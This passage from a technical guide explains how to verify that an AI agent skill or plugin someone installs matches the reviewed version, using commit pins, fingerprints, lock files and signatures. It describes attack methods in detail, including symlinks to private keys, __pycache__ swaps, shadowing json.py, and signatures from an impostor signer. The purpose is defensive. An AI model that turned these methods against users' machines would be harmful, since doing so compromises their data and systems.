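A submodule is a folder whose contents come from another repository. Suppose a later version of invoice-parser keeps its PDF reader in a submodule called `scripts/pdf-reader`. Acme's commit then records the PDF reader's commit hash and repository address but none of its files. The pin covers that hash, so nobody can select a different version of the PDF reader without changing Acme's commit. Somebody still has to fetch the second repository and check that the fetched commit matches the recorded hash.

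An ordinary clone leaves the submodule's folder empty. Running `git submodule update --init --recursive` fills it, along with any submodules inside it. In the output of `git submodule status`, a minus sign before a hash means git hasn't fetched the submodule, a plus sign means the checked-out commit differs from the recorded one, and a space means they match. The team should also run the third step inside each submodule to catch ignored files there. The earlier command includes `--ignore-submodules=none` because a repository's settings file can make git omit submodule changes from its status report.

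Git LFS keeps large files on a separate server and puts a short text file, called a pointer, in the repository. The pointer gives the real file's size and SHA-256 digest. If invoice-parser included a 200-megabyte model for reading scanned invoices, the commit would contain the pointer but not the model.

On a machine without LFS, the employee would get the pointer instead of the model, and extract.py would probably fail. `git status` reports a clean folder in either case. `git lfs ls-files` marks a complete file with an asterisk and a pointer with a minus sign. To check the content independently, the team can run `sha256sum` on the model and compare the result with the digest in the pointer, which `git show HEAD:<path>` prints.

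The reviewer needs the real files too, because Acme's repository contains only a hash for the PDF reader and a digest for the model, which don't show what either one does. Both the reviewed copy and the installed copy should include the submodules and large files. Clients may fetch these differently, so it's worth checking the installed folder for empty folders and suspiciously small files after a trial installation.

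### What an install log should record

Suppose the company's security officer later asks for proof that the employee received the reviewed version, and the only record is this:

```
Fetching invoice-parser at 3f9c1e7ab2d4805c6e91f0b7d8a4c25e6b7f1093
Checkout succeeded
Installed invoice-parser at 3f9c1e7ab2d4805c6e91f0b7d8a4c25e6b7f1093
```

The right commit hash appears twice in the log, but the program could have copied it from the catalogue both times. "Checkout succeeded" means only that the git command didn't report an error. A client with the Plugin4Shell flaw could have printed the same three lines while installing an attacker's files, so the security officer can't tell from the log whether the pinned commit was installed.

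A useful log contains values that the program read from the files after the checkout. The tools team's own script might write this (the layout is invented):

```
Plugin:          invoice-parser
Source:          github.com/acme-labs/invoice-parser
Requested:       3f9c1e7ab2d4805c6e91f0b7d8a4c25e6b7f1093
Checked out:     3f9c1e7ab2d4805c6e91f0b7d8a4c25e6b7f1093
Tree:            b81d0f4c92e7a635d1c08e4f7a2b9365c0de1748
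In main:         yes
Working folder:  clean, including ignored files
Submodules:      none
Large files:     none
Added later:     none
Result:          PASS, copied to install folder
```

The script takes "Requested" from the catalogue and "Checked out" from `git rev-parse HEAD`. Because the two values come from different places, a match is evidence that the pinned commit was installed. The tree hash should also match the one in the team's review record. "Added later" is for files the commit doesn't cover, such as npm packages that a client installs after the copy.

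A commit from someone's fork would also pass the comparison, so for the "In main" line the script repeats the history check the tools team ran when it chose the pin.

If git delivered something else, the log would look like this:

```
Plugin:          invoice-parser
Source:          github.com/acme-labs/invoice-parser
Requested:       3f9c1e7ab2d4805c6e91f0b7d8a4c25e6b7f1093
Checked out:     d27b60e1f48a93c5d0b7e2164fa8c93b5e7016da
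Result:          FAIL, commit mismatch; nothing copied
```

The script stops at the mismatch because the state of the working folder no longer matters. The employee shouldn't keep retrying until the installation works, or change the pin to the hash of the downloaded commit. A mismatch can come from a bug in the script, but it can also mean that someone hostile controls the repository. The tools team should keep the downloaded folder without opening it in an agent, and call Acme on the number in the contract.

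## Computing and comparing content fingerprints

The check against the pinned commit takes place in a git clone. The employee's install folder has no `.git` folder, and a plugin that arrives as a zip file may never have had one. To check those files, the tools team can compute a content fingerprint of the reviewed copy and another of the installed copy, and see whether they match. Both computations have to feed the same bytes to the hash function in the same order, which is harder than it sounds even for a single word:

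```
$ printf 'hello' | sha256sum
2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824  -

$ printf 'hello\n' | sha256sum
5891b5b522d5df086d0ff0b110fbd9d21bb4fc7163af34d08286a2e846f6be03  -
```

The only difference is a newline at the end, which many text editors add without showing it.

### Turning a folder into bytes

A folder has no single natural sequence of bytes, so every fingerprint depends on a rule for producing one. Two careful people with the same skill can get different fingerprints because of any of these details:

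| Detail | Why the bytes can differ |
|---|---|
| File order | Sorting by byte value puts `SKILL.md` before `references`, because capitals come first. Dictionary order puts it after |
| Path encoding | Windows separates folders with a backslash. An é in a filename can be one character, or an e followed by an accent |
| Line endings | Windows programs often end a line with two bytes, where Linux and macOS use one |
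| Executable bit | Linux and macOS mark files that can run as programs. Windows has no such mark |
| Symbolic links | A rule can cover the link's text, the file it leads to, or neither |
| Ignored files | One tool skips downloaded packages and another includes them |
| Archive timestamps | A zip or tar file records when each file last changed |

A rule that leaves out more of these details gives the same result on more machines but detects fewer changes. Leaving out the executable bit does little harm, because `python3 extract.py` runs the script either way. Leaving out symbolic links is more dangerous, because an attacker can then add a link called `references/notes.md` that leads to the employee's private keys without changing the fingerprint.

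Ignored files can also affect what runs. Python stores compiled copies of modules in folders called `__pycache__`, and normally runs a compiled copy if the time and size recorded in it match the source file's. Someone who can write to that folder can change what runs without touching the source. It makes sense to include every file, and to take the first fingerprint before anything in the skill has run.

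### One complete algorithm

The following rule needs only standard command-line tools:

1. Stop if the folder contains any symbolic links.
2. List all the files, with paths relative to the top folder and forward slashes.
3. Sort the paths by byte value.
4. Compute the SHA-256 digest of each file's exact bytes.
5. Write one line per file, with the digest, two spaces and the path.
6. Compute the SHA-256 digest of that list. This is the fingerprint.

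On Linux, the tools team can run it like this:

```
cd invoice-parser
find . -type l                                # should print nothing
find . -type f -print0 | LC_ALL=C sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum > ../files.txt
sha256sum < ../files.txt
```

Suppose a toy version of invoice-parser has two files. SKILL.md contains "hello" without a newline, and `references/vendors.md` contains "hello" with one. (No client would accept such a SKILL.md, but it keeps the digests familiar.) The list is then:

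```
2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824  ./SKILL.md
5891b5b522d5df086d0ff0b110fbd9d21bb4fc7163af34d08286a2e846f6be03  ./references/vendors.md
```

The last command turns these two lines into one 64-character digest. If an editor removes the newline from `vendors.md`, that file's line begins with 2cf24dba and the fingerprint changes. Renaming the file also changes the fingerprint, because the path is in the list. Leaving out `LC_ALL=C` changes it too on a machine that sorts in dictionary order, because the two lines swap places.

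The team should fingerprint a plugin from its top folder. Hooks and tool-server settings sit outside the skill's folder, so a fingerprint of the skill alone would miss them.

The programming language Go has used nearly the same rule for years to check the packages users download. Go always writes paths with forward slashes. It can apply the rule to files in a zip or in a folder, so packed and unpacked copies get the same result (Go, 2018).

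### Why each file gets its own digest

It would be simpler to run all the paths and contents through the hash function in one go. The installer for skills.sh, which people run as `npx skills`, does this for skills in a project folder. According to the Skills CLI documentation, it sorts the files by path and then hashes each path followed directly by that file's content, with nothing in between. For the toy skill, the input is:

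```
references/vendors.mdhello
SKILL.mdhello
```

A folder with only one file can produce the same input. If `references/vendors.md` contains "hello", a newline and "SKILL.mdhello", the bytes and the hash are identical. A dishonest publisher could show a reviewer a long reference document with a script's text buried in it, and later deliver the same bytes as a shorter document and a separate script. This is a modest weakness because the reviewer would have seen the script's text, but hashing each file first avoids it.

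NVFlare, NVIDIA's toolkit for training models across organisations, adds a zero byte after each path and after each file's content when it hashes a skill. These separators prevent different sets of ordinary text files from producing the same hash input, but they don't work for binary files, which can contain zero bytes themselves. *mars-agents 0.2.8*, a package manager for agents, hashes each file separately before combining the results, as Go does.

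The sorting step causes problems more often. The Skills CLI sorts paths by the computer's language settings. On a machine set to Czech, `charts.md` can come after `data.md`, because Czech treats "ch" as a letter that follows h, so two colleagues with different settings could get different hashes for the same folder. *skill 0.7.0*, a Rust rewrite of the same installer, sorts by byte value instead. A skill with a `references` or `scripts` folder beside its SKILL.md will usually get a different hash from each program.

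The skill format has no standard fingerprint, so a digest is of little use without the rule that produced it. The tools team's review record should name the rule or include the commands used to compute the digest.

### Hashing an archive

If invoice-parser arrives as a zip or tar file, the team can hash that one file and needs no rule for ordering the files inside. The digest covers everything in the archive, including symbolic links. A client can also check the digest before unpacking, so it never has to process an archive from an unknown source.

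However, archiving the same folder twice can give two different digests. Evil Martians' *Ship agent skills like packages*, a guide by a software consultancy that publishes its own skills, lists the reasons: the order of the files, their permissions, their modification times and a timestamp that the compression program adds. Its suggested settings fix all of these except the permissions:

```
tar --sort=name --owner=0 --group=0 --numeric-owner \
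    --mtime='UTC 2020-01-01' -cf - -C invoice-parser . \
  | gzip -n > invoice-parser.tar.gz
```

The team can also set the permissions with tar's `--mode` option, but a different version of the compression program can still produce different bytes. In January 2023, GitHub changed how it compressed the source archives it generates on request. The files inside were the same, but many projects' builds failed because the archives no longer matched the digests they had recorded. GitHub reversed the change within hours.

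An archive digest also becomes much less useful after installation, because the employee then has a folder and not the archive. So the team should record both the archive's digest, to check the download, and the list of file digests, to check the folder later.

### Cloudflare's discovery draft

A publisher can announce its archives and their digests at a fixed address on its website. Cloudflare's *Agent Skills Discovery via Well-Known URIs* (2026) is a draft format for doing this. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, updated it to version 0.2.0 on March 12, 2026. A publisher puts an index at `/.well-known/agent-skills/index.json`, so Acme's might look like this (with the digest shortened):

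```json
{
  "$schema": "https://schemas.agentskills.io/discovery/0.2.0/schema.json",
  "skills": [
    {
      "name": "invoice-parser",
      "type": "archive",
      "description": "Extracts totals and due dates from PDF invoices.",
      "url": "https://files.cdn.example/invoice-parser-2.0.0.tar.gz",
      "digest": "sha256:4be07c19..."
    }
  ]
}
```

All five fields in the entry are required. The type is `skill-md` for a single SKILL.md file and `archive` for a folder packed into a zip or tar.gz file. The draft defines the digest as "the SHA-256 hash of the raw bytes of the skill's artifact". The client therefore hashes the file as it arrived and doesn't have to sort anything or convert line endings.

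Under the draft, clients "MUST verify downloaded content against the digest in the index" and, if the two differ, "MUST NOT use unverified content". The capitals mark absolute requirements, so a client that shows a warning with an "install anyway" button doesn't comply.

Even if an archive's digest matches, a client must reject the archive if it contains absolute paths, paths with `..`, or links that lead outside the skill's folder, because a malicious publisher can supply a correct digest. The draft also forbids clients from running a skill's scripts by default.

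AgentSkills CLI's *Well-known endpoints* describes an installer that follows the draft and is stricter in places. The installer stops if the digest is wrong, refuses all links, and limits an archive to 1,000 files and 50 MB unpacked. It still accepts indexes in the older 0.1.0 format, which have no digests, so an install log that mentions only "the site's skill index" doesn't show that any digest was checked.

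Published indexes vary too. The Website Specification, a guide to what a good website needs, has an index in the current format. API Evangelist, a site about programming interfaces, has an index that uses a different schema address, the type `skill`, and a `sha256` field where the draft requires `digest`. The index of the insurance platform Root (2026) also uses a schema address that the draft doesn't list. The draft advises clients not to process an index with an unknown schema. A client that ignores this advice might find no `digest` field and install the skill without checking it.

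### When the digest and the file share a server

Suppose an intruder gets into the server for acme.example, where Acme keeps both the index and the archive. The intruder replaces the archive, computes the new archive's SHA-256 digest with one command and pastes it into the index. Every client that follows the draft then downloads the malicious archive, finds that the digest matches and installs it.

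Evil Martians' guide is inconsistent about what the digest guarantees. It says the digest guarantees the skill "the publisher meant to publish", which isn't true after a break-in. Later it says, more accurately, that the digest "protects the trip from us to the installer". The firm also acknowledges that if somebody pushes something harmful to one of its repositories, its website will publish it with a correct digest.

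When the index and archive come from the same server, an encrypted connection already protects them in transit. The digest adds more protection when the archive is hosted elsewhere, such as on the delivery network in the example index. Someone who breaks into that network can replace the archive but can't edit the index on acme.example, so clients will reject the replacement. The digest also catches damaged downloads and outdated cached copies.

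To detect a change by the publisher, or by an intruder with the publisher's access, the company needs a digest that neither of them can edit:

| Where the digest is | What a comparison detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file | Changes since the first installation | Files that were already bad at the first installation |
| Reviewer's record | Any difference from the files that somebody read | Problems the reviewer overlooked |
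| Separate catalogue | Changes by the publisher or its host since the listing | Changes by the catalogue's maintainers |
| Transparency log | A version whose files changed after logging, or that differs between users | A version that was malicious when someone first logged it |

#### Lock files and trust on first use

A lock file is a local record of what an installer fetched. Normally the installer computes the digest from the first copy it receives and treats that digest as correct from then on, which security engineers call trust on first use. The lock file can then expose a later replacement of the employee's first copy of invoice-parser. But if that first copy came from an impostor rather than Acme, the installer will keep accepting the impostor's files and flag any change to them.

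Trust on first use is still useful, because an attacker has to be in place before the first installation and can't wait for a popular skill to spread. The tools team can remove most of the remaining risk by comparing the first installation with the reviewer's record, so that the lock file holds a copy of a digest somebody has already checked.

A malicious program running under the employee's account can edit a lock file in the home directory as easily as it can edit the skill. If the team commits the lock file to a shared repository, other copies of the repository still hold the original digest.

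#### Catalogues and logs

Employees can get the digest from a company catalogue instead of the publisher, but they then depend on the catalogue. OpenClaw lets users pin the catalogue too. With the `--expected-sha256` option, its command for refreshing a hosted catalogue fails unless the file matches a digest the user supplies. Someone then has to distribute a new digest whenever the catalogue changes.

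A transparency log, such as Go's checksum database, lets users check that they received the same content as others without knowing each other. When a developer first downloads a version of a package, Go's tools compare its digest with the one in the log and refuse the package if they differ. A publisher can't give one customer a special version, or replace an old version later, without causing a mismatch. Each machine therefore relies on the digest recorded when anyone's download of that version first reached the log, instead of trusting its own first download.

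Skills have no comparable log in general use. A log needs version names that are supposed to stay fixed, and many skills have none because clients install them from a branch.

### What the installers store and check

| Tool and source | Stored value | What it covers | When the tool uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, zip archive | SHA-256 in the catalogue, if the maintainer adds it | The zip file | On every download |
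| `npx skills`, website index | SHA-256 in the index | The downloaded file | Before writing to disk |
| `npx skills`, project folder | SHA-256 in `skills-lock.json` | Paths and contents, except `.git` and `node_modules` | No documented check on reinstall |
| `npx skills`, user-wide | Git tree hash in a lock file in the home directory | The skill's folder on GitHub | When looking for updates |
| `gh skill` | Git tree hash in SKILL.md | The skill's folder on GitHub | When looking for updates |

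#### Claude Code's zip archives

With Claude Code, the tools team can put a reviewed zip on the company's file server and add its digest to the catalogue (the digest here is invented):

```json
"source": {
  "source": "archive",
  "url": "https://files.company.example/invoice-parser-2.0.0.zip",
  "sha256": "4be07c19d2f5a8630e9b71c4d8f2a6350b7e94c1f06d28a5937ce1b4f8605d2a"
}
```

According to Anthropic's documentation, if the download doesn't match the digest, Claude Code refuses the installation and reports "Plugin archive integrity check failed". The digest is optional, and without it Claude Code accepts whatever the server sends. Archive sources require Claude Code version 2.1.224 or later.

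This arrangement avoids the shared-server problem, because the zip is on a file server and the digest is in the catalogue's git repository. An intruder would need access to both. However, the digest covers only the downloaded zip, not the folder Claude Code unpacks it into or any Node.js packages it adds.

#### The skills.sh installer

For a skill in a project folder, `npx skills` writes an entry like this:

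```json
"invoice-parser": {
  "source": "acme-labs/invoice-parser",
  "sourceType": "github",
  "computedHash": "e8a9f1c2d3b4..."
}
```

The hash comes from the installed files, so a script can recompute it later and detect an edit. AgentSkills CLI's *Lock files* describes another installer that deliberately uses the same format, and recommends running this check in a team's automated tests. The check has to use the same sorting rule as the original hash, and it won't cover `node_modules`.

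The entry contains no commit, so if Acme pushes a change and a colleague reinstalls the skill, the colleague can get new files under the same entry. The recorded hash would show that these are the wrong files, but nobody can use it to find the right ones. A commit hash can be used for both, so the team should record one too. AgentSkills CLI also rewrites the project's lock file on every installation, which replaces the old hash. Running `git diff skills-lock.json` after an installation shows whether the hash changed.

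The user-wide lock file instead stores the git tree hash that GitHub reports for the skill's folder, rather than a hash the installer computes from the files on disk. Skills CLI explains that the installer checks for updates by comparing the stored hash with GitHub's latest one. If another program has altered extract.py on the employee's machine, the two hashes still match and the installer reports no change.

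#### GitHub's skill commands

GitHub (2026) introduced `gh skill` in April, promising "the same guarantees you expect from package managers". When the command installs a skill, it adds the repository, the ref and the folder's tree hash to the header of SKILL.md, so the record stays with the skill if someone copies it to another project.

A package manager such as npm checks a downloaded package against the digest in its lock file. `gh skill` makes a weaker comparison. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the command compares the tree hash in SKILL.md with the one on GitHub, which reveals new releases but not edits to the installed files. Anyone who can edit the skill can also edit the hash, because it is stored in the skill's folder.

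The manual suggests `gh skill update --force --all` for restoring modified files. This replaces the published files with fresh copies but leaves any extra files in place, so a malicious script added to the folder would remain. Deleting the skill's folder and reinstalling is safer.

GitHub's *gh skill install* writes to the header of SKILL.md, so the installed file is never identical to the published one. The installed folder therefore won't match a fingerprint of Acme's published files, even if nothing is wrong. Semantica, a tool that installs skills for several coding agents, handles a similar problem, since it stores a file's hash in the file itself. It hashes the file with a placeholder where the hash belongs, then replaces the placeholder with the result. To check the file later, it puts the placeholder back before hashing. This detects a user's own edits, but an attacker can avoid detection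 by recomputing the hash.

#### Installers that check before writing

Some smaller tools do check files against the lock file. Tank downloads an archive, computes its SHA-512 digest and unpacks it only if the digest matches the recorded one. *ski* checks each skill against its lock file before writing it to disk. A team can't tell just from having a lock file whether its installer makes this check. To find out, it can change one character of the recorded hash in a test project, delete the installed skill and see whether the installer refuses to reinstall it from the lock file.

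### When the fingerprints don't match

A mismatch proves that the bytes differ and doesn't reveal why. Tank's documentation lists tampering on the network, a compromised registry and a corrupted download, but many mismatches have duller explanations. The final digest is no help in finding them, so the team should keep the list of file digests from the review, make a new list from the installed folder and compare the two:

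```
diff reviewed.txt installed.txt
```

This is better than `sha256sum --check reviewed.txt`, which tests the files on the list but doesn't notice additional ones.

| What differs | Likely ordinary cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order of the lines | The two machines sorted differently | Sort both lists by byte value and hash them again |
| Most text files, but no images | Windows line endings | Convert the line endings in a copy and make a new list |
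| Only SKILL.md | `gh skill` added its header lines | Compare the text with the reviewed file |
| Only additional files | Node.js packages, Python caches or files from macOS | Install the reviewed version on a clean machine and compare |
| The archive, but none of the files in it | Somebody packed the same files again | Unpack it in an isolated folder and list the files |
| A download that is far too small | An error page, or an interrupted transfer | Open it as text, then download again |
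| A download shortly after a new release | The address follows a branch, or a cache holds an old index | Fetch the index again and ask the publisher |

Evil Martians warns publishers about indexes that give the digest of a file on GitHub's `main` branch. Once a push changes the file, every conforming client rejects the skill until somebody updates the index. The firm avoids this by copying the files to its own website and computing the digests in the same step, so a fix reaches users only when the website next updates.

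The team should accept an ordinary explanation only if it accounts for the whole difference. If line endings are the cause, converting them must make every digest match exactly. If eleven of twelve files match after the conversion but extract.py doesn't, extract.py needs a separate explanation. An attacker might benefit from harmless differences, since a reviewer who expects them may stop looking. Somebody should also read the lines that `gh skill` added to SKILL.md, because the header can contain settings such as `allowed-tools`. Each additional file needs its own explanation.

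A single changed script in an otherwise identical folder is the most worrying pattern. It could have an innocent cause, such as Acme fixing a bug without changing the version number. The team can look for the altered file in the history of Acme's repository. If no commit contains it, something changed the file after it left the repository, and the employee should stop using the skill while the team investigates the machine. If Acme made the change, the installed folder contains a version that nobody at the employee's company has reviewed.

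## Using signatures to tie files to a publisher

When the fingerprints match, the tools team knows that the employee has the reviewed files. The match doesn't show who released them, because anyone can compute a fingerprint. If Acme signs the fingerprint with a private key, customers can also check that the holder of that key approved those files, but they still have to find out whether the holder is Acme.

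### What a valid signature proves

Suppose Acme's release manager makes a list of file digests, `files.txt`, and signs it with `ssh-keygen`, a common tool for creating login keys that can also sign files:

```
ssh-keygen -Y sign -f acme_release_key -n file files.txt
```

The command writes the signature to `files.txt.sig`. Acme publishes both files, and the tools team runs:

```
ssh-keygen -Y verify -f allowed_signers -I releases@acme.example \
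  -n file -s files.txt.sig < files.txt
```

If nobody has changed the list since Acme signed it, the output begins with `Good "file" signature for releases@acme.example`. That looks like proof that Acme signed it, but `ssh-keygen` takes the name from `allowed_signers`, a text file that the team wrote itself:

```
releases@acme.example ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3NzaC1lZDI1NTE5AAAAI...
```

If the team had copied the key from an impostor's README, the impostor's signature would produce the same message, so the team needs separate evidence that the key belongs to Acme. The team must also compare the list with the installed folder, because the command checks only the list.

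Unlike a plain digest, a signature protects the team even if an intruder on acme.example replaces both an archive and its digest, because the intruder can't sign the replacement without Acme's private key. This works only if the team already has Acme's public key. If it downloads the key from acme.example every time, the intruder can replace the key too.

### Three ways to connect a key to a publisher

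The simplest way is for Acme to publish one key and use it for years. Customers can confirm it once, for example through the support number in their contract. JFrog's *Skills repositories* describes a private registry where publishers can sign skills with their own long-lived keys. The install command checks the signature against public keys that the registry stores. Employees don't have to handle keys, but they rely on the registry's administrators to have stored the right ones. If the check fails, a person at a terminal can continue anyway, but an automated installation stops unless somebody has changed a setting.

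A larger publisher can use a certificate chain. The publisher creates a root certificate, which customers keep, and uses the root's private key to sign a certificate for each team's release key. Customers can then verify any team's signature with the one root certificate, and the publisher can replace a team's key without contacting every customer.

With Sigstore, a free signing service, nobody keeps a signing key. The publisher logs in to an existing account and receives a certificate that ties a new key to that account for a few minutes. Customers need to know which account the publisher uses.

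| Method | What the tools team needs beforehand | What a thief needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Acme's public key | The private key | Acme has to guard the key for years and tell every customer if it changes |
| Certificate chain | Acme's root certificate | A release key and its certificate, or the root's private key | Acme has to run its own certificate authority |
| Sigstore | The exact account name and login provider | Access to the account | Acme depends on the login provider and on Sigstore |

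The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a signature format called Model Signing that works with all three. The foundation designed it for AI models, which often consist of many files, so it can also cover a skill's folder.

### NVIDIA's signed skills

NVIDIA publishes skills that teach agents to use its software, and signs them in OpenSSF's format with a certificate chain. NVIDIA describes this as a public experiment. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* sets out the order of work:

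1. **Scan the skill.** The publisher runs SkillSpector, NVIDIA's security scanner, on the skill's folder.
2. **Review the findings.** Somebody fixes each problem or accepts it.
3. **Complete the skill card.** This document describes the skill's purpose, owner, licence and known risks.
4. **Sign the exact folder that the publisher will release.** The signature covers everything in it except the signature file itself.
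5. **Publish `skill.oms.sig`.** The signature file goes at the top level of the skill's folder.
6. **Verify the signature.** The user does this during installation, or an automated test does it.

The fourth step is easy to get slightly wrong. If someone corrects a typo after the review, or signs a fresh copy of the `main` branch, the signature covers a version of the files that nobody reviewed.

A valid signature can also cover files that the scanner didn't read. According to NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, a newer description of the process, the signature covers the whole skill, but the scan covers only a "staged subset" that leaves out the skill's artefact and evaluation folders, so a reviewer should read any scripts in them. The newer process also tests whether agents do better with the skill than without it, and NVIDIA doesn't consider a skill ready for release if it doesn't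 help.

To verify NVIDIA's cuOpt skill, which helps agents plan delivery routes, a user would run a command like this:

```
model_signing verify certificate cuopt \
  --signature cuopt/skill.oms.sig \
  --certificate-chain nv-agent-root-cert.pem
```

This strict form fails if the folder contains any file that NVIDIA didn't sign. NVIDIA's documentation recommends it for production, but the example in the company's announcement adds `--ignore-unsigned-files`. With that option, an attacker could add a file called `json.py` next to one of the skill's scripts, and the check would still pass. If the script imports Python's standard `json` module, Python would load the attacker's file instead.

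NVIDIA tells users to check the final installed folder, which catches changes made during installation, including harmless ones. For example, `gh skill` adds lines to SKILL.md, so a signed skill installed with it should fail the check. The team can verify a clean copy first and then account for every difference in the installed one.

NVIDIA's download command fetches the root certificate from the `main` branch of the GitHub repository that holds the skills. Someone who gained control of that repository could replace a skill, its signature and the root certificate together, and a new user's check would pass. The check would still fail for a team that had saved the certificate earlier. It's therefore best to download the certificate once, confirm its fingerprint with NVIDIA through another channel, and keep that copy.

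### What the verifier has to compare

A program that reports "signature valid" may have checked only that some key signed some files. Before relying on the result, the tools team should make these comparisons:

- the files in the installed folder with the signed list
- the signature with the public key
- the certificate, if there is one, with a root the team already trusts
- the signer with the one the team expects
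- the skill's name and version with the ones the team meant to install

The expected signer matters most, because an attacker can pass the first two comparisons with a new key. The team should get the signer's identity from the publisher before looking at the signature. IBM's *Signature verification* gives users of its Granite AI models the exact address to expect, `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, and includes it in the verification command. If users copied the address from the signature, the comparison would succeed no matter who had signed the file.

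The version matters because old signatures remain valid. If Acme signed version 1.4.0 and later found a security hole in it, an attacker could offer customers that version with its original signature.

The team also needs a rule for missing signatures. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a system that checks signatures on agent cards, the documents agents use to introduce themselves to each other. The system blocks a card with a bad signature but accepts one with no signature, even in its strict mode, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. Until it requires signatures, an attacker who can replace a card can leave the signature off. A client can prevent this by requiring signatures from any publisher that has used them before.

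### Signing with a login

Sigstore uses OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. Suppose Acme's release manager signs invoice-parser while logged in as releases@acme.example:

1. The login provider issues a token, a short signed message that names the account.
2. The Sigstore program on the manager's computer creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
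3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that connects the public key to releases@acme.example. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
4. The program signs the files' digests and discards the private key.
5. It records the digest, signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

The tools team may check the signature months later, after the certificate has expired. A trusted timestamp shows whether the file was signed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. The team also relies on Sigstore's root keys. Sigstore's *Security model* describes five keyholders from different companies and academic institutions who share control of these keys.

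An automated build can sign in the same way. GitHub can issue a token to a workflow, a series of commands that it runs for a repository, and the certificate then names the workflow instead of a person:

```
https://github.com/acme-labs/invoice-parser/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/tags/v2.0.0
```

Like any other GitHub address, this identity contains an account name, so a stranger who took over the name acme-labs could create a workflow at the same path and get a certificate with the same identity. Sigstore's certificates for GitHub workflows also contain the permanent ID numbers of the repository and its owner, which the team can compare with its review record. An email identity has a similar problem, because whoever acquires acme.example can receive its mail and may be able to log in as releases@acme.example.

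#### The transparency log

Rekor is a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. The log hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. Changing an old entry would change that final hash, which the operator signs and other people can save. The operator can prove that an entry belongs to a log of a billion by supplying only about 30 hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number that remain.

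The log mainly helps publishers discover misuse. If a thief signs something as releases@acme.example, the log entry is public, so Acme can find it by monitoring the log for its own address. Sigstore suggests that identity owners do this. The log doesn't prevent the theft, and it helps the employee only if someone at Acme is watching the log and warns customers.

The record is also permanent, so signing with a personal email address makes that address public for good. Pseudonymous authors can sign with a separate account or a workflow's identity.

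#### Signed commits and tags

Acme can also sign within git. A signed commit contains a signature over the rest of the commit's text, including the hash of the top folder, so it covers every file. The signature on a signed tag covers the hash of the commit it points to and the name that Acme gave the tag. If Acme signs tags with a long-lived SSH key, the tools team can use the `allowed_signers` file from earlier:

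```
git -c gpg.ssh.allowedSignersFile=../allowed_signers verify-tag -v v2.0.0
```

The `-v` option prints the signed text, which should contain the line `tag v2.0.0`. The team has to check that line because git doesn't compare the signed name with the name in the command. Someone with write access to the repository could point `v2.0.0` at Acme's signed tag for version 1.4.0, and git would still report a good signature.

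A signature that matches a key on the team's own list is stronger evidence than GitHub's "Verified" mark. Someone who breaks into an Acme engineer's GitHub account can add a new signing key and sign a commit with it, or edit a file on GitHub's website, where GitHub signs the commit with its own key. GitHub would mark both commits "Verified", but neither signature would match a key on the team's list.

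### Provenance and trusted publishing

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build process produced an artefact. For invoice-parser, it could link a zip file's digest to a commit in Acme's repository and to the workflow that packed the file.

Trusted publishing controls who may upload a new version to a registry. Traditionally, a developer stores a long-lived token in the build system, and anyone who steals it can publish. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) explains how PyPI, the Python registry, avoids this:

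1. The project's owner tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, it gets a token from GitHub that states its identity.
3. It sends this token to PyPI, which checks the identity against the owner's settings.
4. PyPI returns a short-lived upload token that works only for projects that trust this workflow.
5. The workflow uploads the package.

The npm registry has a similar system, called trusted publishing. When a package uses it, npm's command-line tool also creates provenance attestations automatically, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). npm's *Trusted publishers* says that, by default, configurations created after September 3, 2026 allow only staged publishing, in which a release waits for a maintainer's approval. The owner has to allow direct publishing separately.

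Provenance is most useful for compiled programs, because a user can't easily tell whether a compiled file came from the published source. Most skills aren't compiled, so the tools team can unpack the zip file and compare it with the commit without trusting anybody's build system. An attestation still saves work for someone who has only the zip file, and it gives the registry a commit to compare with the file automatically. If invoice-parser included a compiled PDF reader, provenance would matter as much for that file as for any other compiled program.

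Trusted publishing is still useful for plain-text packages, since a thief can misuse a stored token whatever the package contains. But it applies only where a registry has an upload step. When a client fetches invoice-parser directly from GitHub, anyone who can push to the repository can already publish. In that case, Acme would gain more by restricting who can push and signing its release tags.

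### Three attacks on invoice-parser

#### A valid signature by the wrong signer

A stranger copies invoice-parser, adds a line that sends invoices to an outside server, and signs the result with Sigstore. The stranger uses a free email account called `acme.releases`. The tools team's script might report:

```
Files match signed list:  yes
Signature:                valid
Log entry:                found
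Signer:                   acme.releases@mail.example
Expected signer:          releases@acme.example
Result:                   FAIL, wrong signer
```

Only comparing the signer with the expected one catches this attack. The stranger's log entry is genuine, and Acme won't find it by searching the log for its own address.

#### A stolen publishing credential

What a signature can catch depends on what the thief has stolen:

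| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | What could expose or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A registry upload token | Upload files without Acme's signature | A client that requires the signature |
| Push access to the repository | Change the source and let Acme's workflow sign it | A second person who must approve each release |
| Acme's long-lived signing key | Sign any files, without a public record | Control over the place where customers download files |
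| The login for releases@acme.example | Get a genuine Sigstore certificate | Acme noticing an entry it didn't make |

The hardest case is an attacker with push access to the repository. If the repositories hijacked by the TrojanPony attacker had contained a workflow that signed every release automatically, it could have given the attacker's files a correct signature, log entry and provenance attestation. A long-lived key on a separate device would have been safer, since the attacker couldn't have used it from GitHub. Automatic signing removes the risk of a stolen key but makes the repository account more valuable to an attacker.

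GitHub's immutable releases give publishers some protection, because even a repository's administrators can't change them after publication. GitHub says users who pin to such a release's tag are "fully protected" if somebody takes over the repository. That is true for existing releases, but the attacker can still publish a new one as version 2.0.1. The company's commit pin keeps that version out until somebody updates the pin, and that person should read the changes first.

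#### A signed but harmful skill

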